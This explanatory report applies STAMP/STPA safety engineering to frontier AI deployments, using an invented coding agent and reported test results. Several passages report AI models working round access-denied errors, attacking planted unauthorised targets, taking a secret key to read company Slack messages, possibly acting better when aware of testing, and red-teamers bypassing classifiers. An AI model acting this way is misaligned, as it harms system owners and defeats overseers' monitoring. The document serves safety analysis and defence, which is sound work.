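# Layered controls for enforcing safety constraints on frontier AI deployment

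## What it means to enforce a safety constraint

A safety constraint is a limit on what a system may do, meant to keep it out of states that can lead to harm. Engineers have worked with such limits for decades in reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. AI developers now need them too, because they sell systems that run code, browse the internet and act on other people's computers with little supervision. No single safeguard is reliable enough to maintain such a limit, so the usual approach is to layer several controls, such as a software filter, a team that watches the logs, a law and a condition in an insurance policy. How much safety these layered controls provide depends on what it takes to "enforce" a constraint, which safety engineers explain in two rather different ways.

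A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. When it is released, its developer usually does not know everything it can do. A deployment is a model in use, together with its tools, permissions and users. It can be external, as when a company sells access to customers, or internal, as when the developer's own staff use the model to write code or run research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it for whoever has to approve that use, such as a board or a regulator.

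An invented product will serve as the running example: a coding agent, sold to outside customers, that can run code and reach the internet.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

Most of the vocabulary comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her theory STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a polluted river, or a leaked file. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is, and the plant's engineers may control neither. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard and they should focus on it.

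A safety constraint is the inverse of a hazard. The hazard "aircraft fly too close together" becomes the constraint "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". A further constraint applies when the first has failed: if two aircraft do get too close, something must detect it and keep them from colliding. Leveson and Thomas leave devices out of both constraints because naming one this early tends to hide better options.

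For the coding agent, one loss is the theft of a stranger's data. The hazard is the agent running commands on a computer that the customer has no authority over. Often the computer would be an empty test server and no harm would result, but in the worst case it belongs to a hospital. The constraint is that the agent must never act on such a computer. The fallback is that if it does, somebody must notice and cut it off before the damage spreads.

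### Once round a control loop

A controller is a person, team, institution or program that can act on a process to hold the system to its safety constraint. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to find out what state the process is in, and contain a model of the process.

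For example, a reaction in a steel vessel gives off gas, and the constraint is that the pressure must never exceed 10 bar. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading, called feedback, to the controller, which might be a program or an operator at a panel. The controller uses the feedback to update its process model, which is its current picture of the vessel (9 bar and rising, heater on, vent closed). The pressure is too close to the limit, so the controller issues a control action, "open the vent", and a motor on the valve carries it out. Gas escapes, the pressure drops to 7 bar, the sensor sends the new reading, and the loop starts again.

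The controller responds to its picture of the vessel, which can be wrong. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes major accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and the panel showed that it had moved when it hadn't. The designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had moved. A developer can make the same mistake with a dashboard that counts the commands a filter has blocked. If staff read that count as the number of dangerous commands, they have no feedback about the ones that got through.

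A controller with a wrong picture of the system may take a harmful action, fail to take a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long. Delay is a separate problem, because a vent that takes a minute to open is no use against a pressure spike that takes ten seconds.

Control loops also form a hierarchy, which Leveson calls the control structure. The operator controls the vessel, the plant manager controls the operator's training and instructions, the company sets the manager's budget, and a regulator sets terms for the company. Everyone in the hierarchy needs a process model suited to their role. A refinery manager needs to know the state of maintenance and training, but hardly needs to know the pressure in one vessel at 3 pm. Feedback gets slower towards the top. Leveson points out that standards can take years to write or change, so they may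 lag behind the technology they cover, and that a common remedy is to delegate responsibility to people closer to the process. In frontier AI, where developers replace models within months, this remedy gives much of the responsibility to the developers themselves.

### Several protections as a row of barriers

The more familiar view treats multiple protections as ways to break a chain of events. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) uses the example of an exploding tank. Moisture corrodes and weakens the metal, the tank ruptures under pressure, and fragments hit people and equipment. Breaking the chain at any point prevents injuries, so engineers can keep moisture out with a drying agent, coat the inside with stainless steel, or put a screen around the tank to stop the fragments.

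Defence in depth means using several protections, so that one can fail without causing a loss. In a nuclear plant, cladding round the fuel contains the radioactive material. If the cladding fails, a shutdown system stops the reaction, and if that fails as well, the containment structure around the reactor remains.

The best-known illustration of this view is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which Leveson dates to 1990. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and a loss happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, which are errors by the people at the controls, and others are latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers or managers left behind, perhaps years earlier.

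The Swiss cheese model shows why a second imperfect protection is worth having. If the holes in the slices are independent, the chance that every protection fails is the product of their individual chances of failure. The model also shows the weakness of this approach, which is that a single cause can open holes in every slice. The pesticide plant at Bhopal had many protections, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them together, and the operating company had turned some off, including the refrigeration.

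Leveson criticizes Reason's Swiss cheese model as another version of the old chain-of-events model, and says it puts too much stress on mistakes by front-line workers. The criticism about workers seems unfair to Reason, who traces latent conditions largely to managers and designers. Her criticism of the chain of events is stronger, because some accidents happen without any part failing.

### When every part works and the vessel still bursts

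Leveson retells one such accident, at a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told to follow a sensible-sounding rule that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

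The software met its specification, and more reliable parts would not have helped. The plant lacked a constraint that water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor. Software can enforce this by opening the water valve before letting in the catalyst.

The explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014 is a larger case, in which the protections interfered with each other. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* reports that staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. Liquid in a separation vessel then passed its maximum level, and an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also blocked the gas from escaping. Every protective device had worked as designed until the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it and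 the reactor exploded.

The process models were wrong at several levels. Operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. They had no display of how fast the temperature was climbing, thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and added heat. Both designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

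It is hard to explain this accident with the Swiss cheese model because the device that closed the flare line was itself one of the protective layers, and it helped cause the explosion.

In STAMP's account of causation, which follows from cases like these, losses come from inadequate enforcement of safety constraints, and a broken part is only one way enforcement can be inadequate. Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas the traditional definition uses the probability and severity of failures. Under her definition, missing feedback, bad instructions and conflicting safeguards all count as causes, but risk is not expressed as a number. A board choosing between two sets of controls gets a list of ways each could fall short and still has to judge how likely they are.

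The best evidence Leveson offers that the broader view finds more in practice is a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant. One expert team used HAZOP, the process industry's standard method, which looks for deviations from intended operation. Another used STPA, the hazard analysis built on STAMP. Neither team knew about an incident that had happened after the plant started running. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the cause of the incident. The STPA team found it with less than half the people and time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one plant and is reported by Leveson, who invented the theory. She also says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

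The best way to judge a real deployment is to combine the two views, by counting the barriers between the coding agent and a stranger's server and checking whether the people who can stop the agent ever see its network traffic.

### Why the model alone cannot carry the constraint

If losses arise from interactions, safety is a property of the whole system. Leveson gives the example of a valve: an engineer can measure how reliably it meets its specification, but can't judge whether it is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

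Roel Dobbe applied this argument to AI in a 2022 chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He holds that technical choices about the model or algorithm cannot by themselves make an AI system safe, and that the analysis must also cover the context of use, the people affected, and the formal and informal institutions around the system. He bases this on experience with software in other safety-critical fields, not on experiments with AI models.

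Training belongs among the controls. Unlike a valve, a model can be taught to refuse dangerous requests wherever it is installed, so a good enough model may bring much of its safety with it. But training can't tell the coding agent whether a customer has authority over a given computer. That depends on contracts and ownership, which can change overnight, so people and institutions have to supply the information, keep it current and check it.

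### The five kinds of control

So "control" has to cover much more than software. In Leveson's 2011 book, controls may work through physical design, processes such as maintenance and operating procedures, or social means. Her diagram of a typical control structure puts insurance companies and courts on the same level as regulators. Leveson and Thomas's handbook lists "government regulation, culture, insurance, law and the courts, or individual self-interest" as social controls.

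These fall into five layers, grouped by who acts. Here is one example of each layer for the coding agent, with the feedback it depends on.

| Kind | Who acts | Example | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Engineers at the developer | Network rules let the agent reach only addresses that the customer has registered | Connection logs |
| Operational | Staff on duty | An on-call team can suspend any agent within minutes | Alerts, samples of the agent's activity |
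| Regulatory | A public authority | The law obliges the developer to report serious incidents and admit outside auditors | Incident reports, audits |
| Insurance | An insurer, with the courts behind it | The liability policy pays only if the network rules were switched on | Claims, checks at renewal |
| Cultural | Managers and colleagues | An engineer who doubts the network rules can hold up a launch without harming a career | What people are willing to say aloud |

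Only the design and operational controls can stop a particular command. Insurers, regulators and a healthy culture work by influencing people's decisions. An insurer, for example, can make it expensive for the developer to switch off the network rules. These indirect controls can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. According to one explanation of the 2009 financial crisis that Leveson mentions, once investment banks went public, the risk moved to shareholders, who had little control over the people taking it.

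Leveson calls a design control passive if it protects simply by being there, like a power outlet behind a door that breaks the circuit when opened. An active control has to detect a problem, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before the loss occurs. A machine with no physical connection to the internet is a passive control on the agent. A program that reads the agent's commands and blocks suspicious ones is an active control and can fail in many more ways.

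In AI safety research, "AI control" usually refers much more narrowly to techniques that keep a model from causing serious harm even if the model is deliberately working against them. Typical examples are monitoring by a second, more trusted model and tight limits on what the first can access. These techniques fall under design and operational controls. A law or an insurance clause is a control in Leveson's sense but would not normally count as "AI control".

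## Stating the constraints and mapping who enforces them

STPA has four steps. An analyst decides what the analysis should prevent, draws the control structure, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out what might lead a controller to take them. The first two steps give a team a short list of constraints and a diagram of who enforces them. Leveson and Thomas describe both steps in enough detail for a few people to do them on paper.

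### From losses to constraints

The team first lists everyone with a stake in the system and asks what each of them values. It then turns each value into a loss. For example, if a customer values keeping its code private, the loss is "theft of the customer's code". A loss shouldn't mention a part of the system or a cause, so the list excludes entries like "human error" and "filter failure", which are ways a loss might come about. The team records any loss it deliberately leaves out.

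The choice of stakeholders determines which losses an analysis counts. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent that a generic AI company uses in-house. All six of their losses belong to the company: its intellectual property, its ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue, its legal standing, and its control over its own code and infrastructure. They concede that this seems to understate the stakes, and they treat society as a separate stakeholder to keep the analysis manageable. That is defensible for an in-house tool, but it would be a mistake for a product that could end up on a hospital's server, because harm to patients would count only through its effect on the company's reputation and legal bills.

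Next the team draws the system boundary around the parts its designers have some control over. A hazard is a state of that whole system that nobody ever wants. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because aircraft are meant to fly, and neither is "the agent is connected to the internet" for the coding agent. Leveson and Thomas also ban the word "unsafe" from hazard descriptions, because an engineer can't identify what to prevent from "the aircraft experiences unsafe flight". They suggest merging some hazards if the list has more than about seven to ten.

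Turning a hazard into constraints is then almost mechanical. One of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues identified, which they label H-4, shows the form:

- **H-4, the hazard:** "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model."
- **SC-4a, the hazard inverted:** the safeguards and oversight must always be at least a match for what the model can do and how independently it works.
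- **SC-4b, in case the hazard occurs anyway:** the system must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover.

A company can suddenly break SC-4a without noticing, for instance by swapping in a stronger model and keeping the old monitoring. Since developers can't be sure what a new model can do, a lot depends on SC-4b. Carlucci and colleagues add SC-4c, which applies once a loss has happened. The company must stop the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were too weak, and repair the harm. It may not restart the model until someone has validated the safeguards against the capabilities the model has shown.

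### Constraints for the coding agent

In the example deployment, a customer types in a task, and the agent plans the work, writes code and runs it in a workspace on the developer's servers. From there it can reach other computers over the internet. The customer registers the systems it wants the agent to use, and the developer decides which to accept.

The losses are stolen data, damage to computers or services that people depend on, and any injuries or deaths that follow, whoever the victims are. The hazard is that the agent gains access to a system that its user and developer have not authorised. It gives two constraints:

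- **The access constraint:** the agent must not access any system that its user and developer have not authorised.
- **The containment constraint:** if the agent does so anyway, someone or something must detect the breach and stop it before data leaves or damage is done.

A stranger's server lies outside the boundary, since the developer can't fix its weak passwords or find out what it is for.

Access to a system is "authorised" only if both the user and the developer agree to it, because the user knows which systems belong to the job and the developer knows how far it can trust the agent. The user must also have the right to grant access, either as the system's owner or with the owner's permission, as when a security firm tests a client's network. Authorisation is also limited to a purpose. If a customer registers a public code library so that the agent can download packages, the agent has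 no permission to look for a way into the library's servers. The team should write these assumptions down next to the constraint, because the software that checks addresses can't verify them.

The team has to put a number on the time limit in the containment constraint. In their aircraft example, Leveson and Thomas write that braking must begin within "TBD seconds" of landing and leave the engineers to fill in the figure later. For the coding agent, the figure should come from tests of how fast the agent can move data out, because the existing monitoring team may be far too slow to serve as the standard. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of monitoring its in-house coding agents, in which human review follows about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent can copy a small database in seconds. Another of Carlucci and colleagues' hazards, H-6, is that the agent works faster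 than its overseers can detect a problem and step in. As a fallback, they propose slowing the agent down or holding back its output until the overseers catch up.

If a constraint is still too broad to act on, the team can break the hazard down by asking what it needs to control. Keeping an aircraft from hitting things on the ground requires control of acceleration, deceleration and steering. For the coding agent, the team needs to control the addresses the agent can reach, the passwords and keys it holds, and the accuracy of the list of authorised systems. Carlucci and colleagues' hazard H-1, in which the agent has more permissions than its task requires, applies to the passwords and keys. Their constraint for the aftermath is a reminder that, after cutting off the agent, someone still has to cancel any credentials it obtained, delete accounts it created and restore settings it changed.

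### Drawing the control structure

In a control structure diagram, each box is a controller or a controlled process. Downward lines are control actions, upward lines are feedback, and higher boxes have more authority. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) includes an exercise in which people read a guide for on-call engineers, identify the controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback, and then draw and label them. The first draft should be coarse, with one box for "operators" rather than one for each shift.

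Leveson and Thomas fill in the boxes in a fixed order. They start with the responsibility that a constraint gives a controller, then work out which control actions the controller needs, what information it needs, and what feedback would supply that information. For example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect skids, which requires the wheel speeds. The coding agent's operators have to suspend an agent that reaches an unauthorised system. They need a command to suspend it and a live comparison of its connections with the list of authorised systems, so that they know when it has reached a system that isn't on it.

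Worked through for every controller, from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom, the example deployment looks like this:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislature | Passes laws on developers' duties, sets the regulator's powers and budget | Hearings, the regulator's reports, news of accidents |
| Regulator | Demands reports and audits, imposes fines, orders changes | Incident reports, audit findings, complaints |
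| Insurer | Sets premiums, conditions and exclusions, refuses to renew | Application forms, claims, checks at renewal |
| Board | Approves launches and budgets, appoints the head of safety, stops sales | The safety case, audit findings, reports from the safety team |
| Safety team | Decides what kinds of system the agent may reach, grants exceptions, narrows or withdraws the product | Test results, operators' incident logs, the list of open exceptions |
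| Operators | Suspend an agent, cancel its keys, cut its network link | Alerts, live connections compared with the authorised list, calls from outsiders |
| Access gate (software) | Allows or refuses each connection | The address requested, the authorised list |
| Customer | Sets tasks, registers systems, stops a session | The agent's progress reports, the session log |
| Agent | Runs commands in its workspace and on any system it can reach | The output of those commands |

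The insurer sits beside the regulator in the hierarchy, and the operators, the access gate and the customer all act on the agent directly. The agent has its own row because it is also a controller, and the process it controls is other people's computers. Carlucci and colleagues likewise treat their in-house agent as a controller of the company's code.

A line on the diagram shows only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that it doesn't mean commands will be obeyed, so an operator's "suspend" line belongs there even if the agent might ignore the command. Not every influence counts as control. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic controllers have to respond, but the call is feedback, because the pilot has no authority over them. A hospital technician's call to tell the developer that its agent is inside the hospital's network is also feedback. The technician may well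 be the first person to notice, so the operators need a phone number that outsiders can find.

Google, which uses STPA to prevent outages in its services, suggests using Ashby's four conditions for control as a checklist. The insurer has a goal (few claims) and a way to act (the policy's conditions), but its model of the deployment comes mostly from an application form, and it sees very little between renewals. The customer can stop a session at any time. But if the agent works in the background for hours and reports only the finished result, the customer won't see a stray connection, so the developer can't count on customers to enforce the containment constraint.

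Google's engineers frequently find missing or inadequate feedback when they draw these diagrams, because software developers put much more thought into commands than into the information that comes back. One program at Google lowers a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 it received far too low a figure for one critical service and scheduled a large cut. The designers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in if a cut was wrong, but the program sent no notice, and the cut caused a major outage. A developer could repeat this mistake by delaying every extension of the coding agent's access for a week without sending the request to a named person who has the power to refuse it.

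The diagram can be small. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says a typical one has 10 to 15 boxes. He describes one with only four, in which his team saw at once that a controller lacked the information to make its decisions. In his experience, the hard part is choosing how much detail to include, which his team found a major challenge to teach in a two-day workshop.

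### What the published frameworks leave blank

AI developers don't publish diagrams of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues tried to reconstruct a control structure from the developers' published safety frameworks. They used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method engineers apply to a plan before they build the system. Its input is a "concept of operations", a document that sets out who the controllers will be, what they may do and what feedback they will get.

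The researchers wrote such a document for a generic developer. They drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies' reports on their models and their risks, and laws in force, mainly California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. They then listed each control relationship in a row, with its controller, action, controlled process and feedback, and marked each element as explicit, implied or absent. Where the sources did not address a governance matter, they recorded the gap rather than guessing. From these rows they derived requirements the plan would have to meet to be coherent. In a second pass they compared the requirements with outside evidence, such as research on how monitoring works in practice, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts. They turn any requirement that outsiders cannot check into a request for disclosure. The findings they report come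 from the first pass.

They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies across 21 control relationships. The frameworks are fairly detailed about everyday enforcement, such as access controls, monitoring and code review, and the open questions there are mostly about quantity: whether a 30-minute delay is short enough, or whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. There is much less about who makes the rules and who coordinates the people applying them. Four control actions have no named executor:

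- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53 requires risk assessments and incident reports, so an outsider should be able to find out who is responsible for them.

The most important gap for the coding agent is probably that the access policy has no owner. Carlucci and colleagues found the same problem with four enforcement mechanisms: access control, the list of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxing, which confines the agent to a restricted environment. The sources describe each mechanism but not who writes the policy it applies. An access gate can enforce its list perfectly even as the list gains a reasonable-looking exception every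 week. Code reviewers wouldn't see the combined effect of many small changes because they look at one change at a time.

They also found that an executive-level safety officer can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but that the sources name nobody with the matching power to narrow deployment. This somewhat overstates the gap, because another row in the researchers' table has the same officer making "scaling decisions", which include restricting the scope of deployment. The sources still don't name a person who can pull back a model already in use, whom everyone would be looking for during an incident. The table also lists no feedback for either of the officer's decisions, so the sources don't explain how someone who approves a model early would learn that it was going badly.

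Companies may well have people in these roles without saying so publicly, and Carlucci and colleagues claim only that the public record doesn't show them. Their generic company is also a composite of three developers. It can include a control that only one of them describes, so a real company's published framework might have more gaps than the study found. The study covers in-house use, where everyone who gives the agent instructions works for the developer. A product sold to outsiders adds customers whom the developer hardly knows.

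The results also depend on the analyst, who must use judgement to choose the losses, the boundary and the controllers. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents. They used a language model to help parse the material and checked its output by hand. An earlier paper, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), gives some idea of how much analyses can differ. It also examines an agent working inside an AI company, focusing on theft of sensitive code. Mylius lists 18 hazards to their eight, and the ones he shows are things the agent does, such as sending sensitive data to outsiders. Theirs are mostly weaknesses in the surrounding organisation, such as safeguards that lag behind the model. Part of the difference comes from the narrower threat he studied, but a team that started from his list would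 write constraints for the agent, while a team that started from theirs would write constraints for the people overseeing it, and the coding agent needs both. A simple precaution is to have two people draft the losses and hazards separately and then compare them.

### What the analysis costs

The best-known figure, reported by Mylius, comes from a 2021 pilot study at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose discovery at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good return if the estimate is right, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and the incidents involved reliability, not an AI agent breaking into computers.

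Later analyses seem to have taken less effort. In 2024, Google put the effort at engineer-weeks per analysis and reported that it had found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a small analysis of a design for showing road closures on Google Maps, which took 26 hours of engineers' time. The software compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent only the differences to the map. If an update was lost, the road would stay open on the map permanently, because the next list would match the last and the software would never resend the closure. Every part worked as designed, but the software had no feedback from the map about which closures it was showing. The engineers found this while the system was still a design document, and they estimate that fixing it later would have taken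 months.

All these figures come from people who promote STPA inside Google, and they exclude the effort of learning it. Holthaus reports that only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop turned up, and that most workshop attendees didn't go on to analyse their own systems. Beginners also need an experienced analyst to guide them.

An AI developer should expect to do more work than Google did to build a structure like the coding agent's. Google's engineers could ask colleagues who ran the neighbouring software how it behaved. The regulator, the insurer and the customers don't work for the developer, and some will have reasons not to answer. The developer will also have to redo part of the work for each new model, since a more capable agent can break the assumptions behind every row above it.

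## Design controls on the model and its environment

After writing the constraints and drawing the control structure, a team can start choosing controls. Design controls are a sensible place to start because most of them act before anyone on duty has noticed a problem. Some act on the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others act on its environment, meaning the computers, networks and keys it can use.

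### The order of preference

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they try to make it less likely, then to contain it when it occurs, and as a last resort to limit the damage. A paint factory could remove the hazard of solvent fires by switching to water-based paint. If its customers insist on solvent-based paint, the factory can keep the solvent cool and away from sparks, store it behind fire-resistant walls, and put the offices at the far end of the site.

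The later measures rank lower because they depend on more things going right. Water-based paint needs no alarm or training, but a fire-resistant wall is useless if somebody props the door open. Measures that limit damage also have to work during an accident. Leveson recounts that in the Moerdijk explosion, three remote-controlled containment valves turned out to need manual operation, and the fire at first kept staff from reaching them.

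The order works best early in a project. Leveson notes that starting the analysis after the detailed design leaves fewer ways to eliminate unsafe behaviour, and that changing a finished design is very likely to cause new problems. For example, a developer can easily decide before launch not to give the coding agent an email account, but removing the account is much harder once customers rely on it.

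Here is where the main design controls fall for the coding agent:

| Control | Place in the order | Acts on | Main cost | How a failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding a capability or tool | Removes the hazard | What the agent is able to do | Jobs the product can't do | The agent does something it should have no means of doing |
| Safety training | Makes it less likely | The model's choices | Refusals of legitimate work | A forbidden action in the logs |
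| Input and output classifiers | Make it less likely | Text and the model's internal activity | Computing power, delay, false refusals | False alarms bring complaints, misses bring nothing |
| Restricted access for vetted users | Makes it less likely | Who can use the riskiest abilities | Background checks, customers turned away | Odd behaviour from a trusted account, or a call from a victim |
| Isolated execution | Contains it | The programs the agent runs | Engineering work, slower jobs | Activity outside the workspace |
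| Network isolation | Contains it, or removes it if there is no connection at all | Connections | Engineering work, blocked downloads | Traffic that an independent log records and the gate never approved |
| Minimal privileges | Limit the damage | Keys and permissions | More requests for approval | A key used for something outside its task |

Strictly speaking, the hazard begins only when the coding agent enters someone else's system, so isolating its workspace makes the hazard less likely. The table still lists isolation as containment because people who design isolation assume that the agent, or code it has run, is already misbehaving.

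### Taking away abilities and tools

The simplest control is to leave out a capability, such as internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards that accompanied the company's strongest released model, describes using an offline version of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. This version also doesn't let the model install software during a run. These limits are workable in a benchmark because everything can be supplied in advance, but a commercial coding agent needs software libraries and access to customers' systems, so cutting every connection would remove much of what customers pay for.

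A developer can also choose a less capable model. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" in cybersecurity, which means roughly that it can find and develop exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper model from the same family. When OpenAI tested the models on flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, Astra produced working attacks in 31.5% of cases, Sol in at most 5.5%, and GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three, in none.

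If most customers want bug fixes and tests, the developer can use a weaker model, which makes every other barrier harder for the agent to break. The developer gives up performance on difficult jobs and has to repeat the comparison with every upgrade, since a future cheap model may be as capable as Astra is now.

### Training the model to stay within bounds

Refusal training makes a model less likely to use a dangerous ability but doesn't remove the ability. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it can make the model refuse harmless work. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to the most severe requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for avoiding needless refusals fell slightly, from 0.989 to 0.978.

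Training also has to withstand people who try to get the model to ignore it. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI built the set from prompts designed to beat earlier models. Even with that advantage, Astra failed to refuse about one prompt in twelve.

The access constraint depends more on how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI ran two relevant tests. In the first, when the models hit a barrier such as an "access denied" error during office work, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the second, the testers gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, unauthorised target in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

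The first result is more worrying for the coding agent, even though the barriers were mostly low-stakes. An error message is often the only sign an agent gets that a computer is off limits, and Astra looked for a way past the barrier in almost a fifth of the runs. OpenAI warns against reading too much into the second test's result of zero, because the test covered only two planted services.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages without asking permission. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than its predecessor for searching out credentials.

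Training failures show up only in the model's actions, so developers have to look for them. Tests may miss them if the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This suggests that test awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though Astra may have recognised some tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

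### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate program that sorts material into allowed and forbidden. OpenAI screens Astra conversations in two stages. A fast classifier first scans each one for anything related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it finds something, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high.

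For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers add a further check by reading patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output for a second check, then either resumes or stops it. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one.

The clearest outside measurement comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, which tested Astra with safeguards on. According to OpenAI's summary, the safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six of these requests still got a substantive answer. The model allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures measure refusal training and classifiers together, and they give equal weight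 to every answer to a harmful request, although some answers are much more dangerous than others.

Monitoring a model can take substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used to monitor its research models at roughly 20% of that used to run them, with large variation between tasks. The monitoring system runs activation classifiers on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. Because the system is designed to detect misbehaving agents rather than malicious customers, the 20% figure is only a rough guide to the computing power needed to filter a product.

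Users complain about false refusals, but a harmful request that gets through may go unnoticed until someone uses the answer. Developers therefore have to use both people and programs to attack their own classifiers. One part of OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the compute used to run the model under attack. These attacks found new ways past the safeguards, which OpenAI then addressed. Four private testing firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI still expects some widely reusable bypasses to exist for any model of this kind, so a safety case can't assume that a classifier won't be bypassed.

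Classifiers, like training, can't determine whether a customer has authority over a computer. A classifier can detect hacking, but it can't distinguish a permitted security test from a break-in without being given the list of authorised systems.

### Restricted access for vetted users

Much defensive security work looks like an attack. To decide which flaw to fix first, a defender may need to prove that an attacker could exploit it. A filter strict enough to stop criminals will also stop the defender. Developers can avoid this problem by setting different limits for different users.

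OpenAI is opening Astra's cyber capabilities in stages through a programme called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber. It began with a limited set of organisations and kept its full cyber safeguards on. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Daybreak Blue, the tier for approved defenders, requires individual members to turn on extra account security. In this tier, Astra refuses defensive work less often, but monitoring continues and the most dangerous kinds of help remain blocked. OpenAI plans to allow more advanced work as it develops more precise safeguards and stronger verification. Accounts that it considers risky get stricter limits than ordinary users.

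Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved demonstrating an exploit under the ordinary access tier and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Since the model plainly has the ability, these gaps indicate roughly how much the ordinary safeguards restrict defenders. Daybreak Blue also has limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests under that tier.

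Vetting fails when someone steals a trusted account or an approved user goes beyond the agreed purpose. OpenAI includes both in its threat model. Either could be hard to spot because the activity would look much like the approved work. Vetting also doesn't stop a model from breaking into a computer on its own initiative, which OpenAI treats as a separate danger that its safeguards must cover alongside malicious users.

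### The UK simulation of out-of-scope attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested whether Astra would go outside a simulated cybersecurity exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people download. The exercises were hard to solve, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

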